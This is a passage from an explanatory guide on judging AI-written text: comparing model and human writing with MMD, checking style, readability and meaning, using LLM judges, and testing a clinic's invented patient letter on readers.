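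The person asking can affect medical advice too. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may or may not need surgery. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, every model committed to a recommendation in every case. When the patient spoke in the first person and was anxious about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases. All three models also recommended one type of open surgery less often when the patient was speaking. The advice changed even though the scans were the same, although a cautious answer to a frightened stranger may be good judgement.

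The clinic can guard against this by separating the decision from the wording. First, a clinician decides what Ms Okafor needs to do and how certain the clinic is, or a model decides this from a plain third-person summary that a clinician then checks. The model then writes to her in whatever register suits her, and a nurse compares the letter with the decision, especially words like "probably" and "might".

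## How to judge whether the result is appropriate

A nurse can check the facts in Ms Okafor's letter by comparing it with the clinician's decision. She still has to judge whether the letter is appropriate, meaning that it suits the situation and serves its purpose for the reader. People often merge three separate questions when judging this: whether a text resembles what people write in that register, whether it has the requested attribute, and whether it serves its purpose for the reader.

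This invented notice from a landlord's solicitor shows how the answers can differ:

> TAKE NOTICE that, pursuant to clause 7(b) of the Agreement, the Landlord requires the Tenant to remedy the aforesaid breach within fourteen days, failing which the Landlord shall be at liberty to commence proceedings for possession.

A tenant could read this notice twice without realising that she has two weeks to put something right or may lose her home, even though it is formal and solicitors often write notices like it.

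| Text | Typical of its register? | Has the requested attribute? | Works for the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solicitor's notice | Yes | Yes, it is formal | No |
| A notice that opens "You could lose your home" | No | No, it is too plain | Yes |
| Ms Okafor's letter, returned unchanged after a request for more formality | Yes | No | Yes |

### Comparing a model's texts with people's

Before using a model for patient letters, the clinic might want to know whether it writes them as the nurses do. Nieth and colleagues built a test for this kind of question. A program counts the 67 Biber features in every text, which makes each text a point in a space with 67 dimensions. The nurses' letters would form one cloud of points and the model's letters another. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the clouds are. It starts from the similarity of two texts:

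k(x, y) = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

Two texts with identical feature counts have a similarity of 1, and the value approaches 0 as they grow further apart. The setting σ controls how fast it falls, and the researchers base it on the typical distance between human texts in the register. Then:

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

Each average covers every possible pair, including each text paired with itself. If the model writes as people do, its texts are as similar to human texts as human texts are to one another, and the terms cancel out.

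Suppose contractions are the only feature and σ is 1. Two letters by nurses have standardised rates of 0 and 2, while two letters by the model both have a rate of 1.

| Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nurse and nurse | 0.57 |
| Model and model | 1.00 |
| Nurse and model | 0.61 |

MMD² is 0.57 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. The average rate is 1 in both groups, so comparing averages would show no difference. MMD² is above 0 because the nurses' rates vary and the model's don't. If the model had written one letter at 0 and one at 2, MMD² would be 0.

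Two samples of human writing also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts and measured the distance between them. The upper end of the 95 percent interval was about 0.0025 in every register, so if a model's texts are farther than that from human texts, the gap is larger than two sets of human texts would normally show. All the human texts predate ChatGPT, and the researchers cut every text to roughly 400 words.

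All seven open models exceeded this limit in all five registers, mostly by so much that the human range is too narrow to see on the charts. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the same features to tell human texts from model texts.

| Register | Closest model family | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Qwen 3 | 98.8% |
| BBC news | Qwen 3 | 95.4% |
| Introductions to research papers | Apertus | 95.1% |
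| Stories from an online forum | Qwen 3 | 92.3% |
| How-to articles | Apertus | 92.0% |

A single classifier for all the registers was right only 88.1 percent of the time, which supports judging each register separately. The rankings also support this, since the Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, wrote more like people than the 70-billion-parameter models in three registers but not in the other two. A clinic therefore can't assume that the largest model, or the one that writes the most natural news, will write the most natural patient letters.

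Adding one to three human-written examples to the prompt usually changed little. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news became much closer to the human texts, although its conversations were better with one example than with two or three. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, but its code is public, so anyone can run the same comparison on a newer model.

MMD doesn't work for grading a single letter, because one text can't reproduce the variety of a collection. In the example above, if the clinic compared only the nurse's letter with a rate of 0 against both nurses' letters, MMD² would be 0.43, worse than the model's 0.35. A single letter with a rate of 1, which neither nurse wrote, would score better than the nurse's real one.

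Most patient letters are also too short for the feature counts to be stable. Nieth and colleagues consider them stable only in texts of about 400 words or more, and Ms Okafor's letter has 60.

The clinic can use MMD to choose between models or prompts if it has several hundred letters of each kind. For a single letter, it could use a reference range, as its laboratory does for blood results. If 95 percent of the nurses' letters have between 40 and 140 words, a letter of 300 words is worth checking. A letter inside the range may still be poor. Nieth and colleagues warn that even the texts closest to human writing are not necessarily fluent, correct or convincing.

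### Checking one text for a requested attribute

Researchers usually check a single text by measuring one attribute, such as formality or reading level. These scores, including the steering errors reported earlier, are only as reliable as the tool used to measure the attribute.

A style classifier learns from labelled texts to estimate how likely a new text is to be, say, formal. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) points out that a classifier needs training texts for every style and ignores how far the style has shifted, so it would pass both a slightly formal letter and an absurdly formal one. Keywords can also skew its estimate. A classifier that has learned to associate "pursuant" with formality might accept "Pursuant to the foregoing, ur sample clotted lol".

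Style embeddings don't need a named style. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, after training that brings texts by the same author close together. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* uses them to calculate two scores:

away = (1 − similarity of rewrite and original) ÷ 2

towards = (1 + similarity of rewrite and exemplar) ÷ 2

The similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a rewrite with a similarity of 0.6 to a nurse's letter gets a "towards" score of 0.8. An unrelated text with a similarity of 0 still gets 0.5, and that doesn't indicate partial success. A rewrite that copies from the exemplar can also score high, so the paper measures overlap separately. These embeddings were trained on Reddit posts and may miss the differences between a patient letter and a laboratory note.

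Readability formulas are the usual check on reading level, but their scores agree poorly with readers' judgments. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in research on plain-language summaries, had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings. Dale-Chall, which counts unfamiliar words, had the highest correlation, at 0.37.

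One summary described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5, but most of the readability formulas put it at college level or higher. The disease's long name probably raised the grade level, and the formulas can't measure how much the explanation beside it, "a very serious lung disease", helps readers.

Cachola and colleagues asked five language models to rate the summaries, and the models did better than any formula, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. All these figures are rough because there were only 60 summaries. For example, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

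The reliability of an LLM judge depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained classifier and two LLM judges with human ratings of whether a rewrite had achieved the requested change. The table gives the correlations.

| Task | Classifier | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing praise and complaint, English | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
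| The same, Hindi | 0.61 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| The same, Bengali | 0.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 |
| Removing toxicity, English | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Removing toxicity, Hindi | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 was a good judge here and Llama 3.1 8B was nearly useless, so an LLM judge's approval means little unless the model is named. Even GPT-4's ratings matched people's much less closely on fluency, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.43. An overall score that combined the best of the older measures had correlations of only −0.04 to 0.32 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for GPT-4's overall score.

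Praise and toxicity are easier to recognise than most differences of register. In Pauli and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B's ratings of how well a rewrite had changed a sentence's formality had a correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings. That correlation is high enough to make the model useful for comparing two prompts over hundreds of letters, but too low for deciding whether one letter is formal enough.

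A judge model may also reward the habits the clinic wants to remove. Peng and colleagues found that two recent models favoured answers with an unneeded "not X, but Y".

Giving the judge a reference text and adjusting it against human ratings both seem to help. *RAVEL* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human preferences 88 to 92 percent of the time, and that a high-quality reference text contributed more to this than any other part of the set-up. The clinic could therefore give the judge a good letter for the same situation. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) had people rate rewrites first, then adjusted the judge's scoring instructions until its decisions followed those ratings. This kept the judge from giving too much weight to fluency and novelty.

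### Checking that the meaning survived

Suppose a model has to rewrite "Sample of 3 March clotted, not analysed" for Ms Okafor. It might produce one of these:

> We couldn't test your blood from 3 March because it had clotted.

> Sample of 3 May clotted, not analysed.

The first is a good rewrite. The second has the wrong date but shares six of its seven words with the original, so a measure of word overlap such as BLEU would score it higher. Such measures don't distinguish deliberate changes of wording from errors.

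Pauli and colleagues built a test to show this. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that kept the content but changed the style a lot, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the 500 samples, and the researchers wrote the rest. Three people rated how well each rewrite kept the content. The table shows each measure's correlation with human ratings, first on rewrites that earlier studies had collected from existing systems and then on the new test.

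| Measure | Existing systems' rewrites | New test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a scorer trained on human ratings) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the older data, three of the four similarity measures appear to do about as well as the judge or better. According to the researchers, this is because those systems' successful outputs happened to stay close to the source. The measures fail when the style changes a lot, and the new test is designed to expose this, so it exaggerates how badly they would do on light edits. But turning a laboratory note into a patient letter does require a large change of style.

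The field has long relied on doubtful measures. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on rewriting. Of these, 33 used at least one measure that nobody had checked against human ratings, and 21 had no human evaluation. Of the 68 that had one, 67 left out details such as who the raters were or how many rated each text. Only three papers reported statistically significant results.

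Ostheimer and colleagues sensibly call for validated measures, repeated runs and significance tests, among other things. But the results of Pauli and colleagues show that validation can mislead too, since BLEU would have passed validation on the older data.

A checklist is more dependable for a letter with a handful of facts. *FactPICO* (2024) uses a similar method for plain-language summaries of medical trials. Evaluators rate how accurately the summary reports each element, such as the patients, the treatment and the outcome, then mark any statements the model added that aren't factual. Summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2 were simpler than those by Alpaca, an older and weaker model, but also less factual. A single similarity score wouldn't have shown where the errors were.

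### Testing the text on readers

The simplest test with readers is to ask them to rate the text, but their ratings help only if they resemble the intended reader. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), people read machine-written summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. Those who knew least about the topic found the simplest version much easier to read and understand than the most complex one, while those who knew most showed no significant difference. If the clinic tested two letters on its own doctors, they might see no advantage in the plainer one.

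Intended readers can't check a text's facts. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) has scientists from outside computer science judge whether they can follow a simplified computer science text, and then has experts in the field correct it.

Readers can also wrongly believe they have understood a text. A comprehension test catches this by asking about the content. Agrawal and Carpuat (2024) used such questions to check whether simplified texts still conveyed what the originals did. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested health information on 50 people with no medical training. Each person read three summaries written by experts and, for three other topics, asked questions of a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote a summary to suit them. After every summary, the readers answered comprehension questions and rated the text on nine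 qualities, including simplicity and how well it explained unfamiliar ideas.

The ratings barely correlated with comprehension (no stronger than 0.08). The study had 50 readers, so a weak link is still possible, and many perfect scores on the personalised summaries would have made one harder to detect. Still, if people who understand a text well rate it barely higher than people who don't, we can't tell from ratings alone whether Ms Okafor will understand her letter.

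Readers scored about 9 percent higher on comprehension after the personalised summaries than after the expert ones, with 27 of the 50 improving and 13 doing worse. Personalisation may not be the reason, because the summaries also differed in length and style, the readers had already discussed the topic with the chatbot, and everyone read the expert summaries first.

When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a reader's profile, the share of its added explanations supported by a check against medical literature fell from 64 percent to about 50 percent. The check used only five short extracts per claim, so an unsupported explanation may still be true.

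Other comparisons of human and machine summaries disagree. Chan and colleagues cite *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) as evidence that people can understand human-written summaries better even when they rate both kinds alike. Neuroscience News reports the opposite from a study by Markowitz, in which GPT-4's summaries improved the public's understanding of science. The result probably depends on how good the human summaries are and which questions readers are asked, so the clinic needs to test its own letters.

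Legal texts need to be judged the same way. *Translating Legalese* (2023) had a legal professional check summaries of US Supreme Court opinions for accuracy, then gave members of the public either an expert's summary or a simpler one written by a model. It measured the effect on these readers because readability and word-overlap scores describe only the text.

The last test is to measure what readers do. The clinic could send two versions of its repeat-test letter to patients at random and count how many book within two weeks. It would need about 300 patients per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference between booking rates of 70 and 80 percent. Booking rates can mislead too, because writing "URGENT: contact us about your blood" would probably get many patients to book but also terrify people who have nothing wrong with them. The clinic should therefore also count worried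 calls.

### Whose judgement counts

A judge's measured agreement with people can depend on which people rated the text. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

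Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of over 0.6 with the average of the others, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did, so the judge wasn't simply too weak to follow them. Narayanan also tested five smaller models from the same family. The average correlation with the experts was 0.13 for the smallest model and 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times the size, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at about 0.05 or below for all six. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowdworkers' depended more on which article it summarised.

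Narayanan doesn't claim either group is right and doesn't know why they differ. Part of the reason may be that the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores. The finding comes from a single data set, but it shows that raters can agree with one another and still measure something other than what a study needs. If doctors and patients disagree about a letter, the average of their scores doesn't represent the view of either group.

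Raters given the same task in the same language also differ. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), two sets of German style ratings on a five-point scale matched on only four of ten texts, though they never differed by more than a point. One rater's 4 may therefore mean the same as another's 5, so a pass mark of 4.5 would be too precise.

Clinicians judge whether the facts in the clinic's messages are right, and readers' answers show whether they understood them. The people the clinic is writing to should have the most say on courtesy, but they won't all agree. Some patients find it friendly when a clinic uses their first name, while others find it disrespectful, often because of their age or where they grew up. Choosing one form of address by majority vote would keep offending the minority.

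The clinic can instead record each patient's preference. Until it has asked, it should use the form of address that would do less harm if wrong. "Dear Ms Okafor" may seem a little stiff to some patients, but it will insult very few.

### Evaluating the letter to Ms Okafor

Suppose a model has written this letter, and the clinic wants to use the same prompt for every patient whose sample has clotted. The letter and all the results below are invented.

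> Dear Ms Okafor, Thank you for coming in on 3 March. Unfortunately, your blood sample clotted before we could test it. This is quite common and nothing to worry about. Please call us on 01632 960 001 to book another test when it suits you. You don't need to fast.

The evaluation starts from the situational profile for a patient letter, with a lay reader at home and nobody to ask. A nurse then checks whether the content gives that reader what she needs:

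| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The sample of 3 March clotted | Pass |
| There is no result yet | Unclear, because the reader has to infer it |
| The clotting isn't a sign of illness, and the letter doesn't claim she is well | Fail, because "nothing to worry about" sounds like the all-clear |
| She needs another test | Unclear, because "when it suits you" makes it sound optional |
| The phone number and fasting advice are correct | Pass |
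| Nothing from another patient's letter, and no instructions meant for staff | Pass |

A program compares the letter's length, sentence length and use of contractions with the ranges in the nurses' letters, and all three fall within them. An LLM judge, given one of the nurses' letters for comparison, rates the letter 5 out of 5 for warmth.

The clinic would normally correct the failed line at this point. But suppose nobody had noticed it, and the letter went to 20 people who resemble its patients, including some older people and some who learned English as adults. They rate it 4.6 out of 5 on average. Then they answer four questions without looking back at it:

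1. Does the clinic know whether your blood is normal?
2. Does the clotting mean that you are ill?
3. What should you do next, and how soon?
4. May you eat before the test?

Eight of them answer the first question with "Yes, it's fine". The letter is typical, warm and popular, and it has misled two readers in five about their health. The nurse rewrites the middle:

> This is quite common and doesn't mean anything is wrong with you, but we don't have a result yet. Please call us on 01632 960 001 this week to book another test.

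The clinic needs new readers for the revised letter, because the first group has already seen the questions. It should also fix its pass rule before it sees their answers:

- Every content check must pass. A high score for warmth can't make up for a wrong date.
- No reader may make a mistake that could cause harm, such as believing that a result exists.
- At least 18 of the 20 readers must know what to do next.
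- No group of readers may find the letter disrespectful, even if the overall average is high.
- A measurement outside the nurses' range, or a low score from the judge, sends the letter back to a nurse but doesn't fail it.

Twenty readers are enough to catch a common misunderstanding but can miss a rarer one. If none of them makes a particular mistake, the true share of readers who would make it could still be as high as 14 percent (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). With 60 readers and no mistakes, the limit falls to about 5 percent, which would justify using the larger group for a letter about a tumour.

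The clinic can't gather 20 readers for every letter it sends, so it uses this test to approve the prompt and the model together, and must repeat it when either changes. A nurse still checks the content of each letter. If the clinic wants an LLM judge to take over some of that work, it should first try the judge on a set of letters, some with planted errors such as a wrong date, a missing phone number or an unfounded "you're fine", and count how many errors the judge misses.
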